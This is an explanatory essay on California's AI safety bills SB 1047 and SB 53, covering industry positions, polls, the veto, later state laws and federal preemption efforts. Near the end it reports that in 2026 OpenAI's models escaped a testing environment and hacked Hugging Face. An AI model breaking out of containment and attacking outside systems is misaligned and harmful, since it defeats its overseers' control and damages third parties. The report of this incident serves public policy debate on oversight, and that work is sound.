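Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in February 2024. The bill led companies and investors to take positions on specific legislative text, which no survey had asked them to do. Most of the investors and large AI companies that spoke up opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic shifted to lukewarm support after the legislature softened it. Many of them explained their positions in letters, so we can compare their claims with the bill's text and with what they stood to lose.

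### What the bill required

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied only to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned, or further trained, somebody else's covered model would take on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A state agency could change the computing thresholds from 2027, but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise with inflation.

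The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other harms of similar severity. The bill did not say how many deaths count as mass casualties.

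A developer would have had duties at four stages:

- **Before training**, it had to protect the model from theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. The company had to publish a copy, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public.
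- **Before release**, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- **Every year**, it had to review its safeguards and send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor.
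- **After a safety incident**, such as the theft of a model, it had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) stressed that the bill had no licensing regime. That is correct, since the developer would decide for itself whether a model was safe to release. But if the developer judged badly, the attorney general could sue and ask a court to stop the release. The bill therefore went somewhat beyond requiring testing and disclosure.

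The main civil penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill capped them at 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a company that had spent $100 million on computing would face up to $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also seek uncapped damages, including punitive damages.

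A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's computing thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance. One seat was for the AI industry and another for the open-source community, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

### What the August amendments removed

Much of the public argument was about an earlier and tougher version of the bill, which Wiener amended on 15 August. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. The amendments dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. Executives would no longer have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the state could seek civil penalties from a developer only if there was harm or imminent risk. Developers had to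 take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety. The amendments also added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and removed rules on how companies priced their models and computing.

Most of the opponents' letters predate these changes. The National Venture Capital Association's letter (NVCA, 2024) seems to have been out of date when it arrived on 6 August. The association attacked a requirement to rule out any "hazardous capability" in a model, but four days earlier Andreessen Horowitz had quoted quite different wording from the same part of the bill.

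### Who took which side

| | Position | Would the bill have bound them directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | No, but it had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers |
| Y Combinator and more than 130 founders | Opposed | Very few of them, if any |
| National Venture Capital Association | Opposed | No |
| Engine, an advocacy group for startups | Opposed | No |
| Google and Meta | Opposed | Yes |
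| OpenAI | Opposed | Yes |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Supported | Yes, through his company xAI |

Sources differ on how many founders or companies signed the Y Combinator letter. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* counts more than 130 founders, Geek News Central (2024) more than 140 founders, and ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* over 140 companies. About half of the companies Y Combinator was supporting worked on AI.

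OpenAI opposed the bill, although *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) lists it among the supporters. The letter it sent to Wiener on 21 August has "OPPOSE" in its heading (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because weapons and competition with China are national matters, and that state laws would form a patchwork. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI named some provisions but objected to them mainly because state officials would enforce them. Wiener agreed that a law from Congress would be better, but he did not expect Congress to pass one.

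Party loyalty was a poor predictor of who would support the bill. Musk and Marc Andreessen both backed Donald Trump that summer but disagreed about SB 1047. Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, all Democratic members of Congress from the San Francisco Bay Area, opposed the bill, although a fellow Democrat wrote it.

Musk announced his support in a post on X on 26 August, calling the decision "a tough call" and writing that California "should probably pass" the bill. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that Musk said he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years.

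Anthropic took longer to decide. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it would support the bill only if legislators made the changes it listed. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible if a catastrophe happened, rather than prescribe safety measures in advance. Companies would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but they would choose what went into it. They would share liability for any catastrophe that resulted from a weakness in their plan. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which measures worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

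The legislature made some of these changes. It dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and the references to perjury, but it kept the 72-hour deadline (Anthropic had asked for 15 days) and the requirement for cloud companies to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024). He added that the company was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

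Some employees of AI companies were keener on SB 1047 than their employers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team, called the bill a step in the right direction, though not enough. He told CalMatters that he supported it partly because it protected whistleblowers, The Markup reported. The bill would let employees report a dangerous model to the state even if the company had broken no law. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) describes a letter in which two former OpenAI researchers attacked the company's position.

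### Would it have hurt startups?

Hardly any startup would have had to comply with SB 1047, although opponents' most common objection was that it would hurt startups. The bill applied only to a company that spent over $100 million on computing to train a single model, or over $10 million to fine-tune somebody else's covered model. Anthropic told the legislature that fine-tuning on that scale was rare. By the NVCA's own figures, more than 850 Californian AI startups had raised $31 billion so far in 2024, an average of about $36 million each. The typical startup probably raised much less, because a few giant deals pull up the average.

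In its letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) replied that even young AI companies "routinely exceed this threshold". It cited several startups, including some of its own, that had raised well over $100 million to cover training. But a company that raises $100 million does not usually spend all of it on one model. The firm also pointed to three existing models, made by Google, Meta and OpenAI, that were above the computing threshold for fine-tuning. That threshold did not apply to them because none was a fine-tuned copy of somebody else's covered model.

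Engine (2024) made a better argument, that the bill would hurt startups indirectly. Most startups build on models that other companies develop, and they benefit when those companies compete on price and quality or give their models away. If the bill discouraged anyone from developing or sharing models, startups would have fewer to choose from. This is plausible, but Engine did not estimate the size of the effect, and the cost of an audit might not deter a company willing to spend $100 million on computing.

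Engine also worried that the bill would reach more companies as computing became cheaper. But the bill's threshold was in dollars, so if the price of computing halved, a training run that used to cost $150 million would cost $75 million and no longer be covered. The bill would have covered more companies over time only if more of them spent enough to meet the threshold. The legislature could later have lowered it, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledged, but legislatures can change the threshold in any law.

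### Would it have stopped companies from sharing their models?

Opponents thought the bill would end the release of open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Meta's open-weight Llama models had more than 300 million downloads by August 2024.

One of their arguments concerned the shutdown requirement, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. Andreessen Horowitz read the version of early August as requiring exactly that. In the final text, the requirement covers only training runs and the models and copies that the developer controls, so Meta would not have needed a way to disable downloaded copies. (SB 53, California's later law, has no shutdown requirement at all.)

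Safeguards are a harder problem. A company that keeps its weights private can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for people trying to get round the refusals. Once the weights are public, anyone with modest skill can train the refusals away. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk, and its definition of modification included "removing safeguards". A developer whose model could really help someone make a biological weapon might still have been able to offer it through a monitored service, but could hardly have published the weights.

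The opponents were right that the bill would have been harder on open-weight models, but only on those with dangerous abilities. In July 2024 Anthropic thought that existing systems were mostly not capable of catastrophic harm, but that future ones probably would be soon. If so, the bill would have changed little for open-weight developers at first and much more later. Whether this is a flaw depends on how dangerous the models become. A founder who expects them to stay harmless would see a growing legal risk with no benefit.

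The bill's definition of a modified copy includes fine-tuned versions that cost more than $10 million to make but, read literally, leaves out cheaper ones, even though someone removing a model's safeguards would normally do it cheaply. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it gives some support to the complaint, common in opponents' letters, that developers could not tell what the bill would require of them.

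### Would developers have answered for other people's crimes?

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer article for Andreessen Horowitz, Midha (2024) said that the bill made developers legally liable for what others did with their models. This omits an important condition. To win damages, the attorney general would have to show that the developer had broken one of its duties under the bill, such as taking reasonable care over safeguards. An attack on a city's water supply planned with a model, for example, would not count as a critical harm if the attacker could have found the same instructions with an ordinary web search, or if the model had not materially contributed to the attack.

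The Y Combinator letter claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". This was wrong even before the August amendments removed the perjury clause, the only part of the bill that could have led to prison. The Markup explains that the clause applied to developers who lied about a model's design or testing. Wiener (2024) disputed the claim in an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully, accepting that perjury has to be wilful but pointing out that executives would be swearing to estimates of uncertain risks, and that lawyers would advise them to list every danger imaginable.

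Even after the amendments, critics could still object that nobody knew what reasonable care would mean for a frontier model. Under the bill, courts would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". With no limit on damages, an investor could sensibly see this uncertainty as a serious financial risk.

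Anthropic accepted the risk of liability. It argued that courts do not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, so it has a duty to try. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, said that "liability is alien to tech", according to The Markup.

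### Who had money at stake?

Google, Meta and OpenAI would have had to comply with the bill, and they opposed it, as self-interest would predict. Their opposition counts against the popular argument, which opponents made to Fortune (2024), that the bill could concentrate power over AI in a few rich technology companies. These three would have been among the most likely to benefit. They may have preferred no rules at all to rules that hurt their rivals more, but regulatory capture is a poor explanation for a bill that most of the big companies fought.

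The founders who signed the Y Combinator letter opposed a bill that would have restrained much larger companies and required almost nothing of their own. A purely selfish founder might have been indifferent to it or even pleased. Their opposition is therefore some evidence of the general wariness of regulation that David Broockman and his colleagues had measured in 2017. It is not strong evidence, because many of these founders relied on open-weight models, and the letter said the bill could send developers to jail. Anyone who believed that would oppose the bill, whatever they thought of regulation in general. We also do not know how many founders saw the letter and declined to sign.

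Andreessen Horowitz had a more direct interest in the bill than most of those founders. It was a leading investor in open-source AI developers, and it said some of its companies were raising enough money to approach the threshold.

Anthropic and Musk came closest to taking a position against their own interest. Anthropic would have paid for audits and accepted new legal risks. But it already had a safety policy similar to what the bill required, and it complained that some other companies had none, so the bill would have cost those competitors more. Nearly all the changes it requested in July would also have made the bill less burdensome. Musk had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis to train xAI's models, but he was also competing with OpenAI, which he had sued twice, and might not have minded a law that slowed it down. Self-interest could explain the support of both, though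 both had also warned about the dangers of AI for years.

Kokotajlo made the clearest financial sacrifice, giving up his OpenAI shares rather than sign an agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company. He did this before the dispute over the bill, to keep his freedom to speak in general, but few others in the debate had given up anything for their opinions.

### Three polls, two answers

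Pollsters asked Californian voters about the bill at least three times in the summer of 2024. None of the polls covered founders or investors.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 9 July | 1,000 voters | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | 62% | 25% |

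The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI regulation. Its release *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that 64% of voters who worked in the technology industry supported the bill and 17% opposed it. The release does not give the number of such voters. If they made up a tenth of the sample, there would be about 100 of them, and the margin of error would be roughly 16 points, compared with 5.2 for the whole poll. Chance alone could not explain a 47-point lead, but the exact percentages would be unreliable. Most people who work in technology are employees, so the result is not evidence of founders' views.

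Bold Decision asked a very different question and got the opposite answer. Its memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), prints the wording but names no client. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would make "small startup companies" potentially pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that it might drive companies away. They read no argument for the bill, and nothing about weapons or cyberattacks. Under the bill, a startup would have had to spend $200 million on computing for one model to owe $20 million for a first violation.

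After critics complained about its earlier polls, the institute wrote the September questions with Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. The main question, printed in full in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, described the new duties, the state board and the attorney general's powers. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and centralise the industry, and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the poll, 53% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported the bill.

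This is the best of the three polls, because people on both sides agreed that the wording was fair. But support was not very firm. When another question named some of the politicians, scientists and companies on each side, only 48% of voters sided with the supporters, while 33% sided with the opponents. Few voters had probably studied the bill, and the 34-point difference in support between the August and September polls suggests that many were reacting to how each poll described it.

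### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, both from Senator Scott Wiener's office. In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) agreed with much of Wiener's case. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected OpenAI's main argument by writing that a California-only law "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He worried about holding back innovation but did not mention startups, open-weight models or liability.

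He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and cost, which are poor guides to danger, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether anyone used the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

These two complaints call for different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the state needs a law that covers more companies, which investors would have liked even less. If the danger depends on how people use a model, the state needs rules for particular uses, as the NVCA had suggested. Such rules suit software that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, but they do little about a general chatbot that helps a stranger make a weapon, because its developer never offered it for that purpose. The remark about basic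 functions is also a little misleading, since the bill's tests and safeguards concerned critical harm and did not set standards for each thing a model could do.

Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. This is reasonable, but it favours waiting, and Anthropic had told him a month earlier that serious misuse might be only one to three years away.

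It is unclear from Newsom's veto message whether these reasons decided the matter. Brice reported that the technology industry lobbied intensely against the bill. But Newsom had already warned at a symposium in May, before Y Combinator or Andreessen Horowitz had sent their letters, that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated AI.

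## How did the industry respond to SB 53 and later state laws?

A year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower AI safety bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Meta and OpenAI, which had both fought SB 1047, later spoke well of it. AI News' *California's new AI safety law* (2025) described public opposition as muted compared with the year before, though investors and trade associations still objected. By then, much of the industry was putting its effort into persuading the federal government to override state AI laws.

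### What changed between the two bills

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach in which companies would choose their own precautions but would have to disclose them. The experts had in mind the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. Wiener based SB 53 on this advice, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as "very light-touch".

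| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 computing operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 computing operations |
| Who has the full duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish it, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it |
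| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Employees whose job includes managing safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, plus uncapped damages | $1 million per violation, and no new liability for harm |

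A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold still has to report serious incidents and publish a basic report on each model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

The state can impose a $1 million fine on a company that breaks its own published plan. For a company subject to all of the law's requirements, that is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fine makes the plan enforceable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible.

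Wiener loosened the bill further in its last weeks to address opponents' concerns. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, covered companies with more than $100 million in revenue and allowed fines of up to $10 million. The amendments also narrowed the list of incidents that companies must report, mostly to those that cause actual harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

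### Supporters

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It preferred federal rules but wrote that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In a letter to the legislature, reproduced in the committee's analysis, the company praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It added that it and several competitors already published safety plans like those the bill required.

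Anthropic argued mainly that these plans should be compulsory because competition might otherwise push companies to weaken them. This concern had some basis, since OpenAI had said it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, as AI News noted. The argument also suits Anthropic commercially, since SB 53, like SB 1047, would cost it less than it would cost competitors with weaker safety plans. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

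Some founders of smaller companies supported the bill too. The startups Elicit and Scorecard registered their support with the legislature, and their chief executives both appear in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. Darius Emrani of Scorecard, a former autonomous vehicle engineer, said transparency had made self-driving cars safer and could do the same for AI agents. Steve Newman, who co-founded eight startups, including the one whose product became Google Docs, called the bill "reasonable and well-informed".

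Wiener's office chose these founders to promote his bill, so their support is weak evidence of what founders in general think. None of them appears to run a company that would be subject to the bill's full duties. Scorecard also sells a platform to people who build AI agents, so it might gain if customers became more interested in safety.

### Opponents, and a request for a federal standard

The committee's list of opponents included only associations and no AI companies or venture firms, though companies can oppose a bill through their trade groups. Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it.

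In a joint letter, these last three groups objected to the $500 million threshold. They argued, as the governor's experts had, that small developers could also build dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before paying a fine, and more flexibility on the 15-day deadline, since a company might not know all the facts by then. The letter is much more technical than the attacks on SB 1047 and contains nothing like the earlier claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

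Investors made almost the opposite complaint about company size. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the law "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players", according to Project Liberty (2025). His warning is hard to reconcile with a law whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. It makes more sense as a fear of what other states would do next. American Innovators Network, a group that speaks for startups, made that argument in *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025). The group shared the bill's aim of transparency but feared 50 different sets of rules for AI models, and asked for a federal framework instead.

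OpenAI (2025) had asked for something similar in an August letter to Newsom that did not name SB 53. It proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had already done both, so it would have counted as compliant from the start. It also compared state AI rules to the California environmental law that made housing much harder to build.

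The final bill made a small concession by allowing the state's emergency office to designate federal rules that companies can follow instead of California's rules on reporting incidents. After the signing, Meta called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

### New York and Illinois

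New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California passed SB 53. Like SB 53, it is a disclosure law, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident, a shorter deadline than California's. The version that first passed had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 keeps the 72-hour deadline but lowers the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, the same as in California.

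Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. Wiener had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 to placate opponents.

OpenAI nevertheless welcomed all three laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote that the laws were moving the country towards a common baseline. He called this "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws and Congress later turns them into a national standard. But a super PAC funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others spent money opposing Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

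Some people who usually favour markets have also come to support disclosure rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### From fighting bills to federal preemption

Federal preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. It appeals to the industry because a company that defeats a bill in California may face a similar one in New York a few months later, while a single act of Congress could block both. Thirty-eight states adopted more than 100 AI laws in the first half of 2025, according to figures in Built In.

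Congress can forbid states to regulate AI without replacing their laws, or it can replace those laws with federal rules. A company that asks for "a national standard" may want either.

The first attempt to override state AI laws would have put almost nothing in their place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of these laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump tried to achieve some of the same result without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

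In May 2026 the White House nearly created a federal testing system, and the dispute over it showed that people in the industry meant different things by a national standard. Under a draft order, companies could have voluntarily given their most advanced models to security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied Trump against it, and that he postponed the signing while executives were already travelling to the ceremony. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like licensing in practice, and that a later president could make it compulsory.

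Sacks had also backed the administration's campaign against state AI laws. He evidently did not want even voluntary federal testing to replace them. OpenAI's support for the order is some evidence that its requests for federal rules were sincere.

The bills of 2026 offered the industry more of a bargain, with federal duties in exchange for preemption:

- **The Great American AI Act** was a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Among the laws it would override, Representative Lori Trahan's office (2026) named California's rules on disclosing training data. Lawyers at DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought the wording could also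 cover the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.
- **The FRONTIER Act** followed in July from the same two sponsors. It would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and undergo independent audits, while setting one national standard for all of these, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI audits, welcomed its narrower preemption in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, complained that it gave whistleblowers no way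 to report violations.
- **A Senate draft** from September would go furthest. Developers would have a duty to design their models to prevent catastrophes, and the government could block the release of an unsafe one, subject to a challenge in court. The draft would override state laws too, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Senate negotiations stalled within weeks. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said his committee could not take up a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Lehane expects a national law in early 2027, after the new Congress convenes, and wants it to include mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Meanwhile, the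 state laws stand, and New York has opened registration for the developers that RAISE covers.

### Lighter duties, exempt startups or greater fear?

SB 53 met less resistance than SB 1047 because it demanded less and spared small companies most of the work of complying, and perhaps also because people in the industry had become more afraid of AI.

The exemption for startups probably explains the least. Hardly any startups would have had to comply with SB 1047 either, and Andreessen Horowitz complained on startups' behalf both times. The $500 million revenue threshold also gave trade associations a new objection. It may have reassured some founders, since nothing like the 2024 letter from Y Combinator and more than 130 founders seems to have appeared against SB 53. But many of those founders relied on free models from companies such as Meta, and they had less to fear from SB 53 even without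 the threshold, because it had no shutdown rule or new liability that might discourage Meta from releasing those models.

The explanation that companies faced lighter duties fits the events of 2025 much better, and Anthropic is the most useful example. It was already warning of serious misuse in 2024, yet it gave SB 1047 only qualified support. It endorsed SB 53 after Wiener replaced SB 1047's prescribed safeguards with disclosure requirements. The new bill was even weaker than Anthropic's 2024 proposal, which had included liability for catastrophes.

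Fear of AI may also have grown by 2025. The governor's experts wrote that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had increased in the few months between the draft and final versions of their report. But OpenAI expressed little alarm in its letter that August. It focused on competition with China and the cost of conflicting rules, and compared state regulation of AI to red tape that might have lost America the Space Race.

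Fear is a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's actions a year later. In the summer of 2026, its models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Forkast (2026). On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such attacks. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including attempts to bypass another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments.

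OpenAI was asking for heavier duties, so a preference for light regulation cannot explain the request. The request also addressed a real gap in the law, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to report incidents that kill or injure people, and a hack that hurts nobody might not count. But OpenAI had other reasons to ask. It needed to repair its reputation, and it says it has already expanded monitoring of its models during training and evaluation. A law requiring the same of everyone would cost OpenAI less than it would cost a competitor that had not started.

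Fear less easily explains OpenAI's support for the Illinois law. The company praised the law on 15 July, about a week before Representative Erin Houchin publicly described an advanced AI system breaking out of its developer's testing environment, apparently the same incident. OpenAI may have already known about it, or its staff may have grown more worried as their models improved. Lehane gave a simpler explanation, that similar state laws would help produce a single national one. A company that expects regulation anyway could accept annual audits in return for a single set of rules.

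Neither fear nor lighter duties explains Musk's positions. He had warned about AI for years and supported SB 1047, the most demanding of the state measures, but in 2026 he lobbied against a proposal for voluntary federal tests. By then xAI was releasing its own advanced models, and a government review before each release could have slowed it down.

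## Why do some investors think AI safety rules are more dangerous than AI?

Some investors who fought SB 1047 believe that restricting AI would do more harm than AI itself. They and their allies give five main reasons, and only one of them, the argument about delay, depends on an AI catastrophe being very unlikely.

| Argument | Main claim | Must an AI catastrophe be very unlikely? |
|---|---|---|
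| Delay | People die waiting for what AI could have done | Yes |
| Capture | Big companies turn safety rules against startups | No |
| Tyranny | Worldwide limits on AI would need a world government | No, but tyranny must be the greater danger |
| Ignorance | Regulators cannot foresee harms, so rules should follow evidence | No, but people must be able to recover from the first serious harm |
| The race | If America slows down, China will lead | No, but losing the lead must be the greater danger |

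Marc Andreessen has made all five arguments at some point, but his views are not typical of most founders. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) compares people living on a universal basic income to farmed "zoo animals", but the founders Greg Ferenstein interviewed in the 2010s repeatedly proposed cash payments from the government.

### Delay costs lives

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June 2023, Andreessen starts from the claim that intelligence improves nearly everything people care about, including income, relationships and lifespan. He considers developing AI a moral obligation because it adds to human intelligence. In the manifesto that October, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder".

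Calling delay "murder" exaggerates a serious argument. A regulator gets the blame for approving a dangerous medicine, but nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a good one, so officials have a reason to be more cautious than the public interest requires. Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. If that holds for AI, delay mainly hurts the public, not investors. But the same reasoning also supports regulation, because a developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

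Andreessen's main historical example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000. The United States built a small fraction of them and kept burning coal, which killed people through air pollution. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence it is safe. He says its inventors wanted to stop nuclear power, but the principle is usually traced to West German policy on air pollution in the early 1970s. American utilities were already cancelling nuclear plants in the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then turned many voters against the technology. An early AI disaster could have the same effect, so a rule that prevented one might speed up AI in the long run. Still,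 Andreessen is right that blocking a fairly safe technology can kill people if they use a more dangerous one instead.

Aviation is a more encouraging precedent for safety rules. The aviation industry asked for the 1926 law under which the US government began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft, because it believed flying could not become a large business without federal safety standards. Flying became common and very safe. But regulators learned a great deal from crashes, and nobody could learn in the same way from an AI accident that killed most of the human race.

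Andreessen doesn't estimate how many deaths a safety rule would cause, but a rough calculation shows that his argument depends on how many people an AI accident could kill. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and a compulsory test delays all of those benefits by 90 days. The delay would cause about 250,000 deaths. If the test guards against an accident that would kill all eight billion people, it would save more lives than the delay loses as long as it lowers the chance of that accident by more than about 1 in 32,000. But if the worst possible accident would kill a few thousand people, the delay would cause more deaths than the test could prevent, even if the test were certain to prevent the accident.

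So anyone who objects to a short delay on these grounds must believe either that extinction is practically impossible or that the test would do almost nothing to prevent it. In his a16z essay, Andreessen dismisses the risk of extinction. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone a "category error" because, he argues, AI is code that people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He adds that the people who fear it offer no testable hypothesis.

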